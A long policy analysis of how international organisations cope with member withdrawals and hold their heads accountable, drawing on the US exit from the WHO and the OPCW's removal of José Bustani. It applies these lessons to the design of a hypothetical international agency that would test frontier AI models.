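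A member government can disable one organ of an organisation by blocking appointments to it, while leaving the rest intact. The United States has blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which was set up to hear appeals in trade disputes, so governments can no longer get a final ruling there. Under the US-China draft treaty on superintelligence, either government could similarly refuse to approve a Director-General.

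Researchers can count formal withdrawals because each has a date and a document. Their statistics therefore leave out most of these other forms of hostility.

### The American exit from the WHO

The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country first paid what it owed for the organisation's current fiscal year.

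The Trump administration gave notice in July 2020 that the US would leave the World Health Organization. Joe Biden cancelled the notice on his first day as president, in January 2021, when it had more than five months left. Trump restarted the process on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and the US government considers that it left on 22 January 2026, according to HHS's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. The notice period was a year both times, and a year's notice can outlast a government with a four-year term only if it is given in the final year.

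The year's notice also did little to protect the WHO's income. The United States stopped funding the organisation and withdrew all its personnel during that year, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). The WHO therefore lost most of the practical benefits of American membership well before the withdrawal took effect.

The United States and the WHO disagree about whether the US withdrawal is complete. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts the unpaid dues for 2024 and 2025 at $278 million and reports the WHO's position that the withdrawal is not complete until the United States pays. The State Department said it would pay nothing before leaving. A senior US health official told ABC News (2026) that the WHO's constitution does not require the country to pay. That does not answer the WHO's objection, because Congress set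 the payment condition.

Congress's wording is also unclear. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* notes that the "current fiscal year" might include part or all of 2026. On a narrow reading, the 2024 dues would be an ordinary debt and not a condition of leaving. Estimates of the debt also differ, and DW's figure of more than $130 million would fit one year's dues instead of two.

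The WHO has no practical means of collecting the unpaid dues. Its members could insist that the United States still belongs, but the debt would then keep growing. The WHO referred the issues raised by the American notice to its Executive Board (WHO, 2026).

Before the exit, the United States provided about a fifth of the WHO's operating budget, according to CIDRAP. The WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 by about the same proportion, though cuts by other donors may explain part of this. At the start of 2026 it planned to cut its workforce by 25 percent, according to domain-b's *US Formally Exits World Health Organization*. The reduced budget was almost fully funded by October.

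Leaving also created a problem for the United States. DW reports that American officials had not yet worked out how to replace access to other countries' health data.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think a member's withdrawal may benefit the remaining members. In May 2025, after the United States gave notice that it would leave, the WHO's assembly adopted a pandemic agreement that American negotiators might have blocked or weakened had they still been taking part. Nobody can test whether they would have, and a pandemic agreement is worth less without such a large country.

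### Sixty-six bodies in one order

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them all. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the bodies redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests. ASIL adds that reviews of other organisations are continuing.

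The order uses one word, withdrawal, for several legally different acts:

| Kind of body | Examples on the list | What leaving involves |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation with its own treaty | International Tropical Timber Organization; International Renewable Energy Agency | Formal notice under the founding agreement |
| Treaty | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | Written notice, which takes effect after a year |
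| Panel or forum without its own treaty | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change; Freedom Online Coalition | Ceasing to attend and pay |
| Part of the UN | Department of Economic and Social Affairs; UN University | Ceasing to take part or pay, as far as US law permits |

Agencies could stop attending meetings immediately, but the order did not end membership of any treaty-based body, and it sets no dates for the exits. The climate convention requires a year's notice, so the United States cannot leave it before January 2027. The separate US withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN's education and science organisation, takes effect on 31 December 2026.

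In an analysis published by the UN University, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas consider the plan more limited than it looks. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and they count only "a handful" of these on the list. They define such organisations as treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The renewable energy agency and several others on the list fit this definition, so their count seems low. They also point out that the United States could not leave the UN University because it was never a member.

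The bodies Trump left off the list better fit the argument that special powers help keep a powerful state inside a body. He did not order an exit from the UN as a whole, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council, or from the World Bank, where it has the largest vote.

The UN's scientific panel on AI was not on the list either, although the United States voted against appointing its members a month later. The panel's experts serve as individuals, so no government has a seat to give up. A hostile government would have to weaken the panel through the UN's budget or through the companies whose research the panel relies on.

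### How often organisations end, and why

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news databases and archives and found 488 exits from international organizations since 1914, including forced suspensions. Of these, 387 were withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. That is between three and four a year, and the rate has not risen recently. About half of the governments that withdrew later returned. The United States left UNESCO twice and rejoined twice before giving notice a third time.

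An earlier study, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 ended. It used survival models, which estimate how an event changes the chance that a surviving organisation will end in a given year. With controls for region, purpose, size and the world wars, the models covered 485 organisations.

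A published study of withdrawals from international organisations found no statistically significant link between an average withdrawal and an organisation's end, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a 60 percent reduction in the risk to a sixfold increase. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reported that the risk rose when a larger share of members left, but the published version finds no clear effect. These results are weak evidence that withdrawals are harmless.

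The withdrawal of a founding member was associated with about five times the risk in the following year, though this estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 20 times. Every member of a new AI body would at first be a founder, so founder status would not help identify which departures pose the most risk.

The study found the opposite for economically powerful states. Their withdrawal was associated with the organisation's survival, and only five of the 51 organisations they left ended. But the coefficient is so extreme that it implies almost no risk of ending. Coefficients this extreme usually occur when a group has no cases of the event, and here probably no organisation in the sample ended in the year after a powerful state left. The model therefore cannot measure how much protection, if any, such a departure gives.

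Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that organisations survive these departures by reforming or by winning the state back. The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget through the US exit announced in 1995. It cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised more money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight other countries had followed by 2017.

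Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, studied a longer period and found that 218 of 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 had ended by 2015, or 39 percent. Her figure is higher than the 25 percent in the 2024 study partly because she counts organisations that merged or were replaced by a successor. Members dissolved 58, let 48 lapse into inactivity and replaced 61 with a new body, while 40 merged or became part of another organisation. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired, but this is weak evidence that a body with a sunset clause would survive, because most organisations have no end date.

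About half of the organisations that ended did so within 20 years of their founding. Technical and scientific organisations had about a 40 percent lower risk of ending in a given year than economic ones, while security organisations did worse than most. In the First World War and the decade after it, only two of 19 technical bodies ended, compared with 14 of the other 28. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a follow-up study, also identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of organisations ending.

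A body that tests frontier AI might not share the durability of technical organisations. One European railway organisation set common standards for rolling stock, but armies moved troops by rail, and rivalry between France and Germany left it practically deadlocked after 1914. It dissolved in 1938. Rivalry between governments that regard AI as a military technology could deadlock a testing agency too.

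Gray studied 70 free-trade organisations over the period 1948 to 2013 and classified about 52 percent as alive, 38 percent as "zombies" and 10 percent as dead. A zombie still meets or has an office, but its members trade less with one another than their size, distance apart and other basic characteristics predict.

This measure can misjudge an organisation, because trade depends on much besides the organisation's work and a body may succeed at something else. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, made little progress on trade but became an important peacekeeper. Even so, Gray's results suggest that inactivity is much more common than formal dissolution.

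### What these studies cannot establish

None of the three studies tests whether a long mandate or multi-year funding protects a body. Even if bodies with ten-year mandates usually outlast those with three-year mandates, governments may have given the longer mandates to bodies they already supported, in which case a longer mandate would not save an unpopular one. Researchers would need to compare otherwise similar bodies whose mandates or funding differed for reasons unrelated to government support, and see what happened after the same government turned against them.

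Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the existing findings. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with many members are less likely to end, but acknowledges that successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them. Gray argues that good staff and independence keep organisations active. She considers whether governments deny both to bodies they expect to fail, but thinks governments would rarely pay for an office and staff if they expected failure.

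Departures can also be a symptom of decline. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, stayed out of its new agreement in 1982, and the council ended in 1990. By then new technology and excess supply from non-members had made it almost impossible for the council to support tin prices. It would probably have failed even if both countries had stayed.

The 2024 study also finds that an organisation is less likely to end when a state that left has returned. But the causation may run the other way, because a state can return only to an organisation that still exists.

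### Losing a funder and losing the country with the laboratories

The invented agency discussed earlier has twenty member states and a budget of $100 million. If a member that pays $2 million leaves, the other 19 can keep the same budget by each paying about 2 percent more. If the member that pays $45 million and is home to most of the developers leaves, the others must each pay 82 percent more.

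Suppose one of the agency's twenty member countries leaves and tells its companies to stop cooperating. Companies release ten frontier models a year, and eight come from that country. The agency still has its treaty, its staff and $100 million, but it can test only two of the ten models before release.

Commodity organisations are the nearest precedent because, like an international AI body, they needed members who controlled what they were trying to manage. Australia produced 30 percent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association also lost other important members, ran short of money and dissolved within a few years. Control is more concentrated in AI, because the United States has most of the computing power in the leading supercomputers.

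The comparison is limited because a producers' association cannot influence prices without the main producers, while a testing agency can still examine a company's model once it is on sale. The agency would find some dangers this way, but too late to prevent the release.

A country that supplies chips or chip-making machines could matter just as much while paying very little. Its departure would hurt a joint laboratory more than a testing agency, which needs less computing power. The damage would come later, since the laboratory could keep using its existing chips for several years.

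In a later brief, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's activity with its past activity. Members of an AI agency could track what share of new frontier models it tested before release and how long each report took. In the example, that share would fall from ten in ten to two in ten, although the numbers of meetings and staff would not change.

### Ways to limit the damage, and what they cost

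A cap on contributions would spread the financial risk. If no member of the agency could pay more than $22 million, the others would have to raise $78 million instead of $55 million, or accept a smaller budget. The largest member would lose less by leaving and might also expect less from the agency.

The agency could also earn its own income. The European commission that controlled shipping on the lower Danube collected dues from ships, ran its own treasury and borrowed from private lenders. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks this kind of authority helped the commission survive the First World War. An AI agency might charge developers $3 million for each test. But in the example, it would lose eight of its ten customers when their government left, and with them $24 million of its $30 million in fees. Fees would also give the agency a financial reason to please the companies it tests.

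A reserve would help the agency outlast a hostile government. After the largest member left, the agency would be $15 million a year short of its fixed costs, so it would need $60 million to last a four-year term. Saving that much at $5 million a year would take 12 years, and members might object to leaving so much money idle. The agency might also not last that long, since 22 percent of the organisations that ended in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's sample did so in their first ten years.

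If the agency had testing sites in several countries, no single host could close all of it. Each site would need its own secure computers and staff, and each would be another place where someone could steal an unreleased model. Even if the other sites stayed open after one closed, they would have nothing new to test if developers stopped sending models.

Members can write rules that let a body keep working when one government obstructs it. A deputy could take over when a post is vacant, last year's budget could continue during a dispute, and the quorum could exclude members that repeatedly stay away. These rules would have helped the Arab Maghreb Union more than extra money. But they also take away some of each government's power to block decisions, so a great power might refuse to join.

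An agency can also reserve some benefits for members. The United States returned to UNESCO in 2023 partly because it wanted a say in global standards instead of leaving them to China. An AI agency could similarly let only members vote on testing standards, or members could speed up market approval for models the agency had tested. They could go further and require the agency's tests for every model sold in their markets, so that it kept some access to a departed country's developers. Companies might then delay releases in those markets, and the departed country might retaliate with tariffs. Urgent warnings are a poor benefit to withhold, because an AI agent that breaks into computers in a non-member country may use those computers to attack members.

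Members also have to decide how easily a government can rejoin. About half of departing governments eventually return, so the agency has reason to keep technical contacts open and make rejoining simple. But the 2024 study cites research on the European Union suggesting that generous treatment of a departing member makes leaving more attractive to the others. The agency could let a government rejoin quickly but require it to first pay any dues it still owes.

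Finally, the founding instrument could keep some duties in force after a member leaves, as ITER's does with construction costs. An AI agency could require a departing government to let its companies complete tests already under way and submit new models for another year. The government might refuse, as the United States refused to pay the WHO. Developers would be more likely to continue if they had signed their own contracts with the agency, though a contract would not protect them from a government that made cooperation illegal.

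## How members hold a body to account

Rules that keep a body running when one government turns against it can also protect a body that does its work badly. Members need a means of correction that a single hostile government cannot easily misuse.

Accountability needs standards, information and consequences, as Grant and Keohane explain in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005). For an agency that tests frontier AI, the standard might be to test nine in ten new models before release. The information would be an audited yearly count of how many it tested, and the consequence of missing the standard might be a smaller budget or a new head.

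Accountability in this sense always comes after the fact, unlike day-to-day control. A council directs the agency when it approves next year's tests, and holds it to account when it compares last year's results with last year's plan. Too much direction weakens the council's later judgement, because a council that chose every test shares the blame for anything the tests miss.

### Who is owed an account

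Grant and Keohane describe two models of accountability. Power-holders answer to those who gave them their power under the delegation model, and to those affected by their decisions under the participation model. The World Bank faces demands for both, since governments created and fund it, but its loans affect poor people who have no seat on its board.

Being affected is hard to turn into a formal right. As Grant and Keohane point out, it would entitle anyone who buys petrol to take part in OPEC's meetings. Frontier AI affects nearly everyone, so an AI agency would need narrower duties to each group:

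- Member governments could expect full reports and a say over the budget and the head.
- Funders could expect accounts of how the agency spent their money, but no influence over test results.
- Affected publics could expect published findings and somewhere to complain.
- Non-members could expect urgent warnings and a chance to comment on draft standards that their companies would have to meet.

Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups or informal networks of officials, but answer mainly to powerful states. The network of national AI institutes is one such informal network, and it is often unclear who gave these networks their powers.

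### What each tool can do

Members have several tools, and most of them either find problems or fix them:

| Tool | What it can detect | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the work programme | Gaps in the plan | The plan, before work starts |
| Regular reports | Missed targets, if the head reports them honestly | Little without further action |
| External audit | Misspent money and unrealistic budgets | Little without further action |
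| Independent evaluation | Poor tests and wrong conclusions | Little without further action |
| Reappointment | A weak record over a whole term | The leadership, once a term |
| Removal | Nothing new | The leadership, immediately |
| Judicial review | Breaches of law or contract | An unlawful decision, often years later |
| Budget cuts | Nothing new | Wasteful spending, though good work may suffer too |

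An audit can identify a problem without getting it fixed. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined the early budgets of the OPCW, which inspects chemical weapons sites. From 1998 the OPCW's external auditor and financial advisers had asked for more realistic forecasts. The organisation continued to budget for dues that 30 members had not paid for at least two years, and overestimated the refunds it would receive for inspections. In 2001 it completed only 200 of 293 planned inspections.

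The OPCW's staff could not have solved all of its budget problems alone. An OPCW official told GAO that the staff would have needed the members' approval to leave unpaid dues out of the budget. Members also owed more than $2 million for past inspections, and the United States owed $1.4 million of that.

Judicial review mainly helps an organisation's own staff. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, which stops a government from using its judges to pressure them but leaves outsiders with few places to bring a claim. Scientists traced the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010 to UN peacekeepers, but US courts dismissed a case against the UN over the epidemic because the UN was immune. A company whose unreleased model leaked from an AI agency could face the same obstacle. The founding instrument could send such claims to arbitration, with a cap on damages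 so that one leak would not bankrupt the agency.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the OPCW in 1997. In May 2000 the members renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a term running until May 2005. By early 2002 the United States, which paid 22 percent of the budget, wanted him to leave.

*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) describes how the United States and four allies first asked Brazil to arrange the departure of the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). When that failed, the United States put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council. The motion needed 28 votes and received 17, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then requested a special session of all the members, who voted on 22 April 2002 to dismiss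 him immediately, by 48 to 7 with 43 abstentions.

The two organs counted abstentions differently. A motion in the Council needed the votes of two-thirds of its whole membership, so abstaining had the same effect as voting no. The full Conference counted only yes and no votes, and the motion won 87 percent of those. Under the Council's rule, the motion would have needed the support of 97 of the 145 member states.

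In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the US representative, Mahley (2002), accused Bustani of mismanagement, including overspending, arbitrary staffing decisions and failing to give the Council clear information during a financial crisis. Mahley also quoted Bustani's private offer to let the United States choose his next deputy. Bustani apparently made this offer on the same day he assured foreign ministers that large contributors would get no special treatment. If the quotation is accurate, it badly damages Bustani's claim to have defended the OPCW's independence.

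In OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani replied that the auditor had just given the 2001 accounts a clean report and that his critics had rejected his offer of an independent inquiry. The clean report does not settle the dispute, because staff can spend money properly even when the budget is unrealistic. GAO's findings support the complaint about budgeting, but GAO also partly blamed members that paid late, including the United States.

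Iraq was another reason for the campaign. The US government complained publicly that Bustani had offered OPCW inspectors for work there against members' wishes. According to a former deputy later cited by the Sun Journal, John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, felt Bustani "had to go", particularly because he was trying to send inspectors to Baghdad. Inspections might have weakened an American argument for war.

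Money may also have influenced the vote. US officials hinted that they would stop paying if they lost, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* (2002), and an official from a country that abstained compared this to blackmail. The vote totals do not show how many governments it persuaded. After the vote, Mahley declined to give details of the alleged wrongdoing, saying that doing so would lead to "trivia and the past", according to the Southeast Missourian (2002). The session's chairman even praised the OPCW's "standards of excellence" under Bustani in an OPCW notice (2002).

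Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no authority over a political decision. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges ruled that ending an appointment early is an administrative decision whatever the motives behind it. They accepted that the special session had been properly convened but called the stated reasons "extremely vague". They wrote that if members could dismiss a head at their "unfettered discretion", officials would be open to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the head's defence.

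The judges annulled the dismissal. They awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005, less any severance he had received, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. They did not decide whether the American accusations were true. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had appointed a successor a year earlier. Kanth (2026) reports in *Trade* that the same tribunal more recently ordered the World Trade Organization to compensate two deputy heads. The ruling came almost five years after a new director-general took office and ended their contracts.

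### Accountability or punishment

The day after the vote, Mahley (2002) told the members in *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* that the Director-General "serves at their pleasure". This treats the head as an agent, who fails by departing from the members' wishes. The tribunal's view is closer to what Grant and Keohane call a trustee, who fails by neglecting the duties of the office. A trustee may have a duty to resist the people who appointed them, as a judge sometimes does. The head of an inspectorate should be a trustee in this respect, because the inspectorate inspects the members.

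Bustani's removal was weak on all three parts of accountability. Members had not defined how bad management had to be before they could dismiss him. No independent inquiry established which problems were his fault. The Chemical Weapons Convention let the Conference appoint a head but gave no procedure for removing one. Some of the complaints were probably fair, but the process gave no way to tell whether a head was being removed for bad management or for being inconvenient.

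Later events are consistent with this. Six months after he left, GAO found that the OPCW still had no comprehensive plan to correct its budgeting, though six months is a short time. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records that members took steps that October to ease the financial difficulties.

Mahley had a serious argument. A head who has lost the support of major members may be unable to run the organisation even if those members are unreasonable, and Bustani's term had three years left. This is a reason to have a fast removal procedure, but the members could still have investigated first.

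### The IAEA and its proposed copies for AI

Under the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, every member sits in the General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors supervises the agency. The Board appoints the Director General for four years with the Conference's approval. It also prepares the budget, which the Conference can approve or send back but cannot rewrite.

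IAEA inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes it to the Board. The Board can call on the state to comply and must report the breach to the UN Security Council. Staff may not take instructions from governments. The outgoing Board chooses some of its successors from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so these countries are rarely absent from the Board, though none has a veto on it. The Statute has no procedure for dismissing the Director General, so the IAEA could face the same dispute over dismissal as the OPCW.

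*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and states follow them, and help spread the benefits. A related agreement would bar countries without agency-certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips.

The agency would develop in five phases, from tests by national AI institutes to audits of data centres. The phases set out in some detail how the agency would come to check companies, but none includes creating a governing board, appointing an auditor or agreeing how to remove the head. Belfield expects the agency to grow gradually, as the IAEA did, so these arrangements could come later. But by then its certificates might determine who can buy chips, and the governments that control certification would have more to lose from new oversight.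 A country that the agency wrongly refused a certificate would also need somewhere to appeal.

Belfield contrasts this agency with an earlier proposal by Trager and others for an International AI Organisation, which would certify each country's regulation instead of inspecting companies and data centres itself. The organisation would hold fewer secrets, so its members could check more of its work, but it would depend on national regulators for evidence.

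The US-China draft treaty and the European plan for a CERN for AI let governments replace the head. If they could do so without giving reasons, both heads would serve at the members' pleasure, as Mahley thought Bustani did.

### Evidence that not every member can see

An agency that tests unreleased models will hold evidence it cannot share widely. A report on how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone make one, and a company will not want the governments of its competitors to read about its methods. Belfield expects institutes to share test results confidentially with partners and probably to publish them with some details removed. Members that are not partners would have to trust the conclusions without seeing the full results.

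Nuclear and chemical inspectors already face the problem that reports members could use to check an agency's work may also reveal other countries' secrets. José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, said that one member had tried, without success, to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report. The member may have wanted to check the inspectors' work or to learn about other countries' factories, and the head of an agency often cannot tell which. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets it give its Board specific information about a state only as far as necessary to implement the agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites related research by Ding, which found that the more complex a nuclear safety technology was, the more trust governments needed before they would share it.

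Members could appoint a few reviewers with security clearance, including some from countries without frontier developers, to read the full files. The reviewers would report only whether the evidence supported the agency's conclusions. Each additional reviewer would make the check more credible but increase the chance of a leak.

Members could also test how well the agency finds dangerous abilities in AI models. Suppose an independent laboratory secretly builds ten such abilities into a model and the agency finds six. Every member then learns that the agency missed four in ten, and nobody has to reveal a company's secrets. The agency might miss a larger share of the abilities that arise in training, because planted ones may be easier to find.

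Some monitoring can be done without revealing secrets. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation, so all members could see the results. However, the results would not show whether the model was dangerous.

### The 118 absent states

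The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, or 61 percent of the UN's members, took part in none. Most of the 118 are in the global South. The count covers only who joined or signed. It may understate the gap in influence, because some countries that signed had little part in the drafting.

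One vote per country would include countries that are now formally excluded, and together they could win any simple majority vote. Equal votes would not necessarily make them influential. The OPCW members who removed Bustani had equal votes, but the largest contributor got its way while 43 governments abstained. Some members could not vote at all, because under the OPCW's treaty members lose their vote if they fall too far behind on their dues. The 30 long-standing debtors owed an average of only about $33,000 each.

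Grant and Keohane stress that those who hold others to account need power themselves, and that small, poor countries often lack it. A government with three diplomats covering every UN body in Geneva will struggle to question an evaluation of a frontier model, even with an equal vote. The agency could pay for technical advisers whom these governments choose and share, and let the poorest members keep their votes when they owe it small sums. Equal votes would still help when members choose the auditor or the agency's head, but they would do less for people whose governments do not represent them.

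### Combining independence with oversight

A fixed term with removal only for cause follows most directly from the tribunal's ruling. The founding instrument could list the causes, such as corruption, leaking secrets or repeatedly ignoring serious audit findings. Three judges from outside the agency could investigate for up to 60 days before members voted. In Bustani's case, such judges could have examined his private offer to the United States and separated his budgeting mistakes from the members' late payments. But the United States could still have threatened to withhold its dues, and members could not have removed a head who was merely ineffective.

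A non-renewable term would stop the head from courting members to win reappointment. It would also prevent members from responding to poor work by declining to reappoint the head, which is one of their milder options, so it suits a short term better than a long one.

Members could also require a political organ to publish its reasons whenever it overrides the experts. Suppose the agency's testers advise a company to delay a model and the council tells the company to release it. The council would have 30 days to publish the testers' conclusion and its own reasons, with any dangerous details in a confidential annex. If the model later caused harm, members would know who had accepted the risk. The council might try to avoid this by pressing the testers to change their advice beforehand, so the testers should file their conclusion with the outside auditor before the council sees it.

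GAO originally meant to review the OPCW's management as a whole in 2002, but OPCW and US State Department officials limited its access. An AI agency's founding instrument could schedule an outside review every three years and guarantee the reviewers access to staff and files. Grant and Keohane point out that transparency accomplishes little without sanctions, so someone also has to follow up on the reviewers' findings. The agency's head would have to accept or reject each recommendation in public, with a deadline for carrying out those accepted, and the auditor would report any missed deadlines.

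A regular review also means no government has to accuse anyone to get one. Three years is a long time in AI, so a quarter of the members should be able to call an early review. The head should have the same right, because an accused official may need an independent inquiry more than the accusers do.
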